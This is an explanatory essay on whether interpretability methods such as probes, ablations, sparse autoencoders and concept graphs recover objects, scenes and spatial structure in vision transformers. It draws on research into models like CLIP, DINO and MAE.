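# Whether interpretability methods recover objects, scenes and spatial structure in vision models

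## How vision transformers process images and how researchers look inside them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2020. Later versions now supply visual features to many larger systems, including chat models that accept pictures and programs that estimate depth from a single photograph.

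Interpretability research tries to explain how a vision model gets from an image to its output. One recent product is the concept graph, a diagram whose nodes have labels such as "wheel" or "school bus" and whose arrows indicate that one concept influences another inside the model. An arrow from "wheel" to "school bus" could mean that the model represents a bus as an object with wheels. It could also mean only that wheels and buses tend to appear in the same photographs and that the model learned this pattern in training. Choosing between these readings requires some knowledge of how the model computes, what its training rewarded and what the researchers' tools can detect.

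### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described the architecture in several sizes. The "Base" size with squares of 16 by 16 pixels is called ViT-B/16 and has 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a school bus, 224 pixels on a side. The model divides it into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 square patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a new vector, also of 768 numbers, called the patch token. The model adds one more vector, the class token, for a total of 197 tokens. The class token doesn't represent any part of the image and starts out the same for every image, but it collects information from the patches as the computation proceeds, and a classifier uses its final value to label the image.

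These vectors don't yet encode where in the image each patch came from, so the model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector specific to one slot in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that the position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional grid at the start of training, and that all spatial relations between patches "have to be learned from scratch". They found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings and the pattern of similarities showed the grid's rows and columns. Some later models handle position differently. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, has no added position vectors and instead adjusts the attention between two patches according to their relative position.

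Each of the 12 layers then performs two operations. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are three short vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and forms the weighted sum of the values:

weights = softmax(query · keys / √d), output = weights × values

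Here d is the length of the short vectors, 64 in this model. Each layer runs twelve of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so anything the token over the front wheel holds about the rest of the bus came through these heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the heads attend and found that some in the lowest layers already attend to most of it, while others attend locally.

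The other operation is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. When researchers refer to neurons in a transformer, they usually mean the 3,072 intermediate values.

Both operations add their output to what was there before. If z is the current set of tokens and LN a rescaling step, one layer computes

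z′ = z + attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

The running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its analysis of language models on it. In a ViT-B/16, the final value of the class token equals its starting value plus the contributions of 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. A researcher can therefore remove or replace a single term and see what changes, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this property. But removing an early term also changes every later term that the model computes from it.

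### What training rewards

The information in the tokens depends on the training objective and is not fixed by the architecture. Most of the models that interpretability researchers study are trained with one of four kinds of objective.

The oldest training method is classification. The model is trained to predict the category of each image in a collection such as ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories. It makes this prediction from the class token alone, and the patch tokens have no targets of their own. The model can learn to use any cue that helps predict the label, including the road under a bus when the label is "bus".

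In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced labels with text from the internet. Their model, CLIP, consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million image-text pairs. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs and trains the networks to place each image close to its own text and far from the other texts in the batch. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict captions word by word. That model learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than one that predicted the same words as an unordered bag, and matching whole texts instead of predicting words made learning a further four times more efficient. The more efficient method may be worse at teaching spatial structure. If a caption places a dog to the left of a bicycle, the image network can score well without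 representing their positions, as long as "dog" and "bicycle" are enough to single out that caption. Their order matters only if the batch also contains a caption that reverses it.

DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains without labels or text. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, typically more than half of it. The student receives small crops as well, and training pushes its output on each crop towards the teacher's output on a different crop of the same image. For example, a small crop showing a wheel and a strip of asphalt should produce the same output as a crop showing most of the street scene. This rewards sensitivity to which things appear together.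 Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) write in *DINOv3* that self-supervised learning works by "leveraging the natural co-occurrences of patterns in images".

Caron and colleagues found that attention maps in the last layer of DINO models trace the outlines of objects, although the models were not given these outlines during training. The effect is much weaker in models trained with labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) gives the overlap between attention maps and the true masks as 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a supervised ViT, where 100 is a perfect match.

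*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) scaled self-supervised training up to a billion parameters and a curated image collection. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also add an objective for single patches, called iBOT. Training hides some patches from the student, which must reproduce the teacher's output at those positions. In long training runs, Siméoni and colleagues saw classification improve steadily while segmentation, which depends on the patch tokens, began to deteriorate after about 200,000 steps. To counter this, they used Gram anchoring, which penalises the student when the similarities between pairs of patches drift from those in an earlier version of the model.

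Finally, masked reconstruction trains a model to predict the pixels in hidden parts of an image. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of the patches at random. The main network processes only the 49 visible patches out of 196, and a small decoder fills in the others. The loss is the squared error on the hidden pixels. With so much missing, copying texture from a neighbouring patch is rarely enough, and the completed images often differ from the originals but are plausible. He and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of inference is linked to learning useful representations.

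None of these objectives includes a term for the number of objects in an image, their positions or how they relate to one another. A model could still learn to represent these things if doing so helps with its training task. For example, a model that has to fill in the hidden half of a bus would benefit from representing where the bus ends, but also from learning which textures tend to appear next to each other. Researchers cannot tell from the training objective alone which of these a model has learned, so they have to examine its internal representations.

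### Neurons, probes and ablations

An obvious way to study a vision model is to pick one neuron and collect the images that activate it most. Sometimes this works well. Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found simple explanations for many neurons in convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that slides small filters across the picture. But the essay also describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated inputs, as a major obstacle. An unsigned explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons?*, gives the example of a neuron that is highly active for cat faces, cars and furry legs, each on its own. If that neuron is active on a street photograph, a researcher can't tell from its activity whether the picture contains a car or a cat. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more things to encode than it has neurons, so it encodes several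 in each.

This seems to affect vision transformers more than convolutional networks, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). Human raters in the same study found neurons harder to interpret, at every layer, than the features from a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features.

Whether researchers work with neurons, features or whole tokens, they can test what the activations contain by training a probe, a small model that predicts a given fact from them while the network stays frozen. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, fitted a linear probe to predict the colour and texture of each patch from its patch token, and scored it on held-out images. A high score shows that a simple readout can recover the information, but not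 that the network uses it.

Weng and colleagues' results show that good probe scores for what a patch looks like are a poor guide to whether the model can distinguish that patch from a similar one elsewhere. They trained pairs of DINO models with and without the iBOT objective. In the two smaller sizes, iBOT left the colour and texture scores roughly unchanged but made the patch tokens worse at matching a piece of an image to its place in the whole and at following objects through a video. With a ViT-B/16, the tracking masks of two overlapping dogs could change places. In the two larger sizes, iBOT improved tracking slightly but lowered all the colour and texture scores in the last layer.

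Low linear-probe scores can also mislead. Kaiming He and colleagues compared MAE models that differed only in the depth of the decoder used during training. A linear classifier on the frozen network reached 65.5% on ImageNet with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with an eight-block decoder. When they retrained the whole network for the task, the two models reached 84.8% and 84.9%. Retraining changes the weights, so the comparison cannot prove that the frozen network already contained the information, but it does show how much a linear probe may understate a network's usefulness for the task.

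In an ablation, researchers replace part of the model's activity with a neutral value and measure the effect on the output. In the residual replacement study, the researchers selected features that appeared to drive a prediction, set each one to its median activation over the dataset, and measured how much the class score fell. If the score for "school bus" falls sharply, the model was relying on those features. A probe cannot establish this because it only reads the model's activity. The fall does not show what the features represent, since ablating a feature that responds to yellow paint could have the same effect as ablating one that responds to entire buses. A small effect does not prove that a feature is unused either, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

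The choice of neutral value matters because an arbitrary replacement can put the later layers into a state that no photograph would produce. Any fall in the score then reflects the strangeness of the input as much as the loss of information. Żukowska and colleagues instead take replacement activations from an edited copy of the photograph, in which software has removed the target object, such as a zebra, and painted in a plausible background. This test is cleaner, but it is less useful for studying spatial structure. It removes the zebra's stripes, shape and location together, so researchers can't tell from a fall in the score which of them the model used.

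### From circuits by hand to automated methods

The idea of explaining a network through its internal connections is older than vision transformers. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms, which they called circuits. *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) collected the articles that followed. This was largely manual work on convolutional networks, and one of its best-known results was a car detector in the network InceptionV1.

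Researchers then turned to language models, where they learned to automate the search for circuits by deleting connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal changed the output. Similar work on vision models followed more slowly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2023 workshop paper by Rajaram and co-authors, "Automatic discovery of visual circuits", as an early attempt. Part of the difficulty is the size of the input. Circuit studies of language models tend to use short sentences, whereas a single image takes up hundreds of tokens, and a graph of all their interactions soon becomes too large to read.

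Most of the concept-level work on vision transformers dates from 2024 to 2026. Early studies split a model's output into contributions from single patches, layers and heads, and later ones examined sparse features and the connections between them. The residual replacement study of 2025 covered every layer of three models (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labels), and its researchers annotated about 6,600 features by hand. In 2026, Żukowska and colleagues published what they describe as the first circuits for vision transformers that specify connections as well as components. The nodes in these circuits are attention heads and MLPs, which have no concept labels. In October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* described the mechanistic study of these models as "still emerging".

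## What it would mean to recover objects, scenes and spatial structure

A list of the concepts in a picture, such as "bus, wheel, window, road, person", is often enough to classify the picture correctly. But the list leaves out structure, so two pictures can share a list and still show different things. A method that recovers structure must at least give different results for two such pictures, and the difference must come from how their contents are arranged, not from incidental differences in lighting or background.

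### Objects, positions and scenes

Object structure covers which parts of an image belong to the same individual thing, and which individual is which when the image contains several of one kind. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi et al., 2025) frames this as whether two image patches belong to the same object. A model can often answer by recognising classes, because a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to one object, but this shortcut fails when the patches come from two dogs. The paper also distinguishes segmentation, which only divides an image into regions, from object-centric learning, a more demanding standard that gives each object its own representation.

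Spatial structure covers where things are and how they are arranged, for example whether one is left of, inside or behind another. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", and describes a format suited to spatial information, which preserves relations in the world as relations in the internal state. Philosophers call this format iconic and machine-learning researchers call it equivariant. If the cat in a photograph moves to the right, an equivariant representation changes in a regular way that corresponds to the movement, while an invariant one stays the same. Invariance helps a classifier, but it discards information about where things are.

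Scene structure covers the kind of place, its layout and what belongs in it. What belongs in a place depends partly on what is usually found there. Toasters belong in kitchens because people keep them there, so co-occurrence is part of scene structure. A model with scene structure would use co-occurrence to predict what a scene is likely to contain, and would keep that prediction separate from what the picture actually shows.

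### Four hard cases

Suppose an image shows two identical cars parked bumper to bumper. A list of its contents, "car", "wheel" and "window", omits that there are two cars. Adding counts ("two cars, four wheels") gives the number of cars but doesn't show which wheels belong to which car. Because the cars look alike, only their positions can distinguish them, so a model needs some spatial information to represent object structure here. But spatial information isn't enough, because a model could represent the position of every patch without representing where one car ends and the next begins.

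Swapping the mouth and one eye in a portrait leaves a list of its parts unchanged, even though the parts are no longer arranged as a face. If a feature labelled "face" responds just as strongly to the scrambled portrait, "facial parts" would be a better label, and an arrow from "eye" to "face" would mean less than it seems to. The patch tokens might still encode each part's position, even though this feature ignores it.

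A list of the objects in a photograph is the same whether a cat is to the left of a dog or a dog is to the left of a cat. Adding the relation to the list doesn't help, because "cat, dog, left of" describes both pictures. The description has to specify which animal is in which place. A model could do this without a concept of "left of" by storing each animal's position, which a later layer could then compare. Showing that both positions can be read from the activations would satisfy a lenient test, but a strict test would require evidence that the model ever compares them.

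For an image of a toaster in a bathroom, the list "toaster, sink, mirror, tiles" is complete, but it omits that the toaster is out of place, which depends on the kind of room as well as the things in it. A model that relies too heavily on co-occurrence could mistake the toaster for a soap dispenser because of the room, or the bathroom for a kitchen because of the toaster. Even a model that identifies both correctly may not represent the mismatch, since it could have recognised them separately.

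### Decodable, used and shown

"The model represents the two cars separately" can mean that the distinction between the cars is decodable (a simple probe can read it from the activations), that the model uses it (the output depends on it), or that a concept graph shows it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

Baker and colleagues sort existing views of representation into levels, which help to distinguish information that can be decoded from information that the system uses. On the most permissive view, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By that standard, the signal leaving the eye already represents which object a person is looking at, although the brain needs much more processing to extract that information. A stricter view requires relevant information to be in a format that the rest of the system could use. The usual test is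 a linear probe, which assumes that later stages can perform a linear readout.

The strictest view requires the state to affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Parts of the nervous system may carry the directions of individual dots and clusters, but perhaps only some of these signals influence the judgement. Interventions can identify which ones do. A causal role still doesn't settle what a state represents. In frogs, a brain region called the optic tectum responds to moving dark spots and helps produce the strike at prey, yet researchers still disagree about what its activity represents.

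What a concept graph shows depends on the method as well as the model. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) extract concept graphs that they call the "world knowledge" of a vision transformer. To keep the graph for a single image readable, they merge a feature's activity at all token positions into one node, so "wheel" has one node however many wheels the photograph contains and wherever they are. The order of the cat and the dog could appear only indirectly, through a feature that responds to one arrangement or through a change in edge weights. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method mainly captures the MLPs and reflects attention only indirectly. This matters because the model can compare the cat's patches with the dog's only through attention.

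This makes it necessary to separate a failure of the model from a failure of the method:

| | The graph shows the structure | The graph does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the structure | The method recovered it | The method missed it |
| The model lacks the structure | The method or the reader supplied it | The graph is right to omit it |

A researcher who has only the graph can see whether it shows a relation between objects, but not whether the model represents that relation. If the graph doesn't show which animal is on the left, the model may lack the information, or merging positions may have hidden it. An arrow from "wheel" to "school bus" is just as ambiguous, because the idea that the wheel is part of the bus may come from the reader rather than the model. Resolving the ambiguity requires evidence from outside the graph, such as a probe or an intervention on pictures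 that differ only in arrangement.

The choice of row also depends on what "has" means. Suppose a probe can read the positions of both animals, but the model doesn't use them to label the image. A graph of what drives the label should then omit the positions, though leaving them out would be an error in a graph meant to show everything the model represents.

### Demanding and lenient definitions of a world model

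Researchers who make larger claims about structure often use the term "world model". *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term lacks a precise definition.

The demanding definitions come from work on agents. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to form a compressed representation of an environment in space and time, and a small controller used that representation to choose actions. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) requires a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions that can handle every kind of sensory data.

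A vision transformer that labels single photographs cannot meet these definitions, whatever its activations contain, because it receives no sequence of events and takes no actions. These requirements are reasonable, since a system that predicts only how observations vary together may not predict what happens when someone intervenes. The Shanghai team also distinguishes a predictive sense of the term from one centred on understanding, in which the model compresses its input into the entities, relations and mechanisms needed to interpret the present situation. An image model could meet at least part of that second description.

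Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a more lenient definition that leaves out simulation and action. Write w for a state of the world, α for the camera that turns it into an image, and f₁ for the layers that turn the image into activations. Let φ be a simple description of the world that people can understand, and g a simple readout such as a linear probe. The activations contain a world model if, to a good approximation,

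φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

For the cat and the dog, φ could give the animal on the left. The equation holds if a simple readout of the activations gives the same answer as a person looking at the scene. This is little more than decodability, so Kenneth Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases.

Under one definition, a network has learned a world model only if no function as simple as the probe can read that model directly from the input. Many vision transformers add position embeddings to their tokens before the first layer, so a probe that reads a patch's location may recover only those embeddings. A learned world model is emergent if no simple function can read it from the output either. If one can, the task itself may have forced the network to represent it, as when researchers find the type of room represented inside a network trained to name rooms.

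A causal world model must also influence some aspect of the output in a predictable way. Kenneth Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive.

The same paper complicates the contrast between modelling the world and learning which things appear together. Statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, before any neural network processes them. A probe that finds such facts in a network may therefore be picking up a pattern in the data. But these statistics are also, in a weak sense, a model of the world, so a co-occurrence pattern may still carry information about structure. It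 is less clear what happens when the pattern no longer holds.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a model's behaviour instead of its activations. In the simplest version, they specify the states that the model ought to track, assign each state an arbitrary label, train the model further on a few labelled examples and see how it labels new inputs. The model should give the same label to inputs in the same state, and usually different labels to inputs in different states. A model that gives every input the same label would fail the second requirement.

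In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, and it did well even on solar systems it had not seen. When they trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied laws of gravity that were nothing like Newton's and changed with the data. A similar test for photographs could treat "cat on the left" and "dog on the left" as two states and vary the breeds, rooms and lighting within each. Because the test involves extra training, it would show what the model readily learns, which may differ from what its activations represented beforehand.

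All of these tests depend on the choice of states. *Beyond World Models* (2025) objects that if a state can contain any abstraction, no result can refute the claim. With images, researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the description in advance, for example the outline of each object, the order from left to right or the kind of room. Kenneth Li and colleagues' definition is the most useful for the question of concept graphs, provided its extra conditions are included. The agent-based definitions exclude an ordinary image classifier whatever its activations contain, and the equation without the extra conditions is too easy to satisfy.

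### Representations that can be wrong

Many philosophers also require that a representation can be false, a condition missing from the equation above. Smoke carries information about fire, but it cannot be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this condition to distinguish representations from information, which it holds is always true.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies this idea to neural networks. She proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The third criterion helps to explain a system's failures. In her example, a language model judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the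 room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that some internal state misrepresents the word's part of speech.

The criteria also apply to relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network with an internal variable for whether two faces show the same expression. When the variable has the wrong value, the network misrepresents the two inputs as the same, which helps explain its wrong answer. One could similarly test a claim that a vision model represents "same object" or "left of".

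Researchers must decide what a feature stands for before they can say that it responded in error. People often see faces in electric outlets. Baker and colleagues note that if a brain region responded identically to faces and outlets, it would represent "face or outlet" under an account based only on information, and neither response could be wrong. The response to an outlet is an error only relative to a task, such as finding other people.

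The same problem arises if a feature labelled "bus" is active on a photograph of an empty street. The feature may stand for a bus and be wrong, or it may stand for the kind of street where buses run, in which case only the label is wrong. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary photographs, because these show buses and streets together. They need pictures of one without the other, and they need to check whether the rest of the model then behaves as if a bus were present.

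*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's on information and use but rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also argues that building a particular task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general. Even if the paper is right about the definition, looking for errors is still a practical way to check whether a node's label is correct.

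### The argument for concept graphs

Chen and colleagues present their graphs as an answer to the question of "how the model understands the visual world". For a claim of this kind to cover objects, positions and scenes, four premises have to hold:

1. The nodes are concepts the model computes with.
2. The edges track real influence inside the model.
3. Nodes and edges vary with objects, positions and scenes, and not only with which concepts are present.
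4. They still do when the usual co-occurrences are broken.

Therefore, the graph recovers the structure of the world as the model represents it.

Chen and colleagues' ablation experiments mostly test whether the nodes and edges affect the model's predictions. They also use photographs of waterbirds on land, which show the birds outside their usual background. None of their main experiments compares images that contain the same concepts in different arrangements.

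Suppose the node labelled "wheel" responds to any dark circle. The graph may still describe part of the computation correctly, but the knowledge that buses have wheels would come from the person who wrote the label.

If the edges don't track influence, an edge may only show that two features tend to be active on the same images. In their general graph, which doesn't depend on any one image, Chen and colleagues multiply each edge's weight by how often the two features are active together, because the raw weights can be large between features that rarely occur together. The weights therefore depend directly on which features occur together in the photographs, so a strong edge alone doesn't prove that changing one feature would change the other.

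A graph with accurate labels and causal edges could still be identical for an image with a cat to the left of a dog and an image with the dog to the left of the cat. It would be a good account of how the model gets from some concepts to others, but it would contain no spatial structure.

Finally, a graph might vary with the arrangement for the wrong reason. Suppose it differs between photographs of a person riding a horse and photographs of a person standing beside one. If most of the riders are on racecourses and most of the others are in stables, the difference could come from fences and straw. A photograph of someone riding inside a stable would help show whether the graph responds to the arrangement or the background. Kenneth Li and colleagues use the term "local world model" for a world model that works only in some situations, and they suspect that this is the most researchers can hope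 to find in general-purpose systems. By that lenient standard, a graph that tracks fences and straw might count as a model of who is riding, as long as the test includes only typical photographs, but the fourth premise rules this out.

The premises need separate evidence for each kind of structure, because a graph could distinguish two cars and still fail to capture the order of a cat and a dog. If a premise fails, the argument doesn't support the conclusion, but the model may still have the structure. The conclusion is about the world as the model represents it, so a graph could be accurate even when the model is mistaken. If the model treats the toaster in the bathroom as a soap dispenser, an accurate graph should contain a soap dispenser.

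## Sparse features and the concepts assigned to them

The argument for concept graphs first assumes that the nodes are concepts the model computes with. To produce the nodes, researchers train a sparse dictionary to find directions in the activations, and then people or software name those directions. The assumption therefore requires both that the model uses each direction and that the direction's name is accurate, and either can be true without the other.

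### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a token

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a common version, the TopK sparse autoencoder. Write x for a token in the residual stream, z for the list of feature activations and x̂ for the reconstruction:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc turns the token into one score per feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's score and adds up the results. The vector b is a learned offset. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The researchers also add a smaller term to the loss that trains features that have stopped activating to describe what the reconstruction misses.

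Suppose that a token over the side of a school bus has only four numbers, (4, 2, 2, 0), that the dictionary has six features, that k is 3 and that the offset is zero. The encoder scores "yellow" at 4, "dark circle" at 2, "window" at 1.2, "tree" at 0.9, "fur" at 0.3 and "sky" at −0.5. TopK keeps "yellow", "dark circle" and "window", and the decoder computes

x̂ = 4 · (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 · (0, 1, 0, 0) + 1.2 · (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 2, 0.72, 0.96)

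The error is (0, 0, 1.28, −0.96). Its squared length is 2.56, about 11% of the token's squared length of 24. The arithmetic is the same for real tokens, which are longer, and for real dictionaries, which usually have thousands of features.

Training a sparse dictionary does not use the concept names assigned to its features. The loss favors any set of directions that reconstructs the tokens with few features at a time, which can favor merging things that occur together. If tokens that contain a wheel nearly always contain asphalt too, using a single direction for both frees one of the k active features allowed per token. The dictionary may therefore merge wheel and asphalt even if the model represents them separately.

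### Reconstruction against readability

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and the number of features that may be active at once, and raising either improves the reconstruction. In the residual replacement work, researchers fitted a formula that predicts the reconstruction error from these two settings, and it explained at least 99% of the variation in every layer of their three models. They chose settings that left less than 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed more features in the dictionary, or more active at once, to reach this level, although the last two layers needed fewer.

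To measure readability, Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduce a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. For images n and m, let aₙ and aₘ be the feature's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let sₙₘ be the similarity of the two images according to a separate model, DINOv2. The score sums over all pairs of different images:

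score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The score gives more weight to pairs of photographs that both activate the feature strongly than to pairs that barely activate it. Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by showing people two sets of images and asking which was more focused on one concept. Across 1,000 questions, the majority chose the set with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and it reached 100% for the largest differences.

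Allowing fewer active features made the features clearer but the reconstruction worse. With one active feature per input, the autoencoder explained 31.3% of the variance in CLIP's activations, and with 50 it explained 74.9%. Pach and colleagues settled on 20, which explained 66.8%. The best feature's score tended to rise with dictionary size, but scores across the whole dictionary improved only until it was about four times as wide as the layer. The widest dictionaries had more clear features, but these made up a smaller share of the total. Chen and colleagues, who train a related kind of dictionary on CLIP, found that both larger dictionaries and more active features lowered monosemanticity. They compromised on 6,144 features with 35 active.

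Sparse features seem clearer than neurons for reasons other than their number. When Pach and colleagues trained a dictionary no wider than the original layer, about 90% of its features scored higher than the layer's neurons.

But a high score does not identify which shared property activates the feature. One of the highest-scoring features in the study was active on pictures of hockey, which are likely to share players, sticks, helmets and ice. Spatial features could also score too low. If a feature were active whenever one object stood to the left of another, its top images might show cats, cups and lorries, and their similarity under DINOv2 would probably be low. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring features could therefore discard the ones that carry spatial structure.

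### What people saw in 6,600 features

The residual replacement study relied on human judgement instead. To test whether features were readable, its researchers first drew 640 random visualisations of features and neurons for each layer, hid which was which, and rated each one as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not (0), with a short explanation. People who work on interpretability may be quick to see patterns, so 16 students without expertise in the field also did the task for about two hours each. The students agreed with the researchers that features were clearer than neurons in every layer.

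The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer in all three models and cross-checked one another's interpretations. The usual display of the whole images that most activate a feature helped little in early layers, where a feature may be active on a single patch. Showing the most active patches made these features interpretable. One first-layer feature detected L-shaped corners when they lined up with the patch grid, but stayed inactive when the same corner was split across several patches.

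Features in the early layers mostly represented colours and lines, and more of those in later layers represented parts and objects. A feature in layer 5, for instance, was active on the foreheads of animals that otherwise looked different. The three models showed similar patterns despite their different training.

Raters found the middle layers hardest to interpret. Some features there represented the narrow space between two objects, or geometric constructs such as vanishing points. A graph that showed spatial layout might well need such features, but they are among the hardest to name, so a reader looking for short labels may overlook them.

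The study's categories also limit what its counts can show about objects. "Object" covers any concrete thing that a feature consistently picks out, and the study's examples are sky, ground, a dog and a dog's nose. A feature can be in this category without distinguishing one dog from another. The study has a category for fixed positions in the frame, but none for relations between two things.

The sample is large for hand annotation but small compared with the dictionaries. Features in one layer are numbered above 2,700, so 200 annotations cover at most about 7% of that layer. A favourable rating also means only that someone saw a pattern. Recruiting non-experts reduces the influence of the researchers' expectations, but both experts and students could still mistake a feature that responds to streets for one that responds to buses.

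### Names from a vocabulary

Naming features by hand is slow and has to be repeated for every new dictionary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, automate it with a toolbox called ViSAE. They train a sparse autoencoder on a model's responses to a set of probing images, match its features to words using CLIP's shared space for images and text, and store the matches in a look-up table. For a new photograph, ViSAE finds the active features and looks up their names, which label the nodes of a concept graph.

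The probing set has 64,000 images and the vocabulary has 16,000 concepts. The researchers sort the concepts into four levels, modelled on areas of the human visual system:

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Colours, edges, curves | "red", "lines" |
| Intermediate | Textures, shapes | "wooden", "striped" |
| Object | Objects and their parts | "dog", "wings" |
| Scene | Motions and relations | "jumping", "looking at", "above" |

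Choosing the images gives researchers some control over which concepts the dictionary can learn. *Inside the Visual Mind* reports that its image set covers concepts 20 times more efficiently than ImageNet, and that its vocabulary improves interpretation accuracy by 28.7% over existing concept sets. These results are relative to other image sets and vocabularies, and a vocabulary can improve on the others overall while still giving many features, especially relational ones, the wrong name.

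A look-up can return only words on its list, so a feature for the space between two objects would get some other name or none if the list had no term for it. The residual replacement researchers similarly object that automatic naming struggles with concepts too subtle for CLIP to represent. Relational words are a particular concern because CLIP's training seldom requires it to distinguish a caption from the same caption with the objects swapped. If CLIP places "above" near pictures of things captions usually describe as above something, a feature for those things could be named "above".

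One-word labels can also be ambiguous. ViSAE labels one feature in the last layer "bark", which could mean the sound a dog makes or the surface of a tree. A reader can't tell which is meant from the graph alone, though looking at the images would probably settle it quickly.

### What would justify the name "jumping"

Chen and colleagues use the path from "barking" to "dog" as an example of what a concept graph might contain. A photograph has no sound, so a "barking" feature must respond to something visible, perhaps an open mouth or a raised head. The label "jumping" is less obviously wrong, since people can recognise a jump in a still picture, but the cues they use also occur without a jump. The top images for a "jumping" feature might share bent legs, a species that photographers often catch in mid-leap, or a background of open sky, and the feature could be responding to any of these.

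As with the bus and the street, researchers need pictures that separate the jump from its usual cues. A "jumping" feature should activate on a frog leaping across a kitchen floor and stay mostly inactive on a horse standing on a ridge against the sky. Researchers also need to look at pictures of jumps that don't activate the feature, which a display of top images never includes.

Knowing where in the image a feature is active helps to check the name assigned to it. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, built an autoencoder for CLIP that attributes each concept to individual patches, and ViSAE also maps its concepts onto the image. If a feature named "jumping" is active mainly on the sky, the name is probably wrong. Activity on the legs fits the name better, but the feature could still be detecting only a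 pose. A token over the legs may also carry information about the sky, because attention moves information between tokens.

Researchers can test a feature's label by intervening on the feature and checking whether the model's output changes as the label would suggest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) describes a feature, labelled "blue feathers", that appeared to matter when a vision transformer identified a blue jay. When the researchers suppressed it, the model answered "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue colouring. If the feature had represented the bird's shape, the model should have chosen a bird of a different shape. The result doesn't show whether the feature represents blue feathers or just blue. To find out, the researchers would have to test it on blue cars or blue walls. *Interpretable and Testable Vision*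 (2025), a later version of the same work, argues that understanding a network takes controlled interventions as well as observation.

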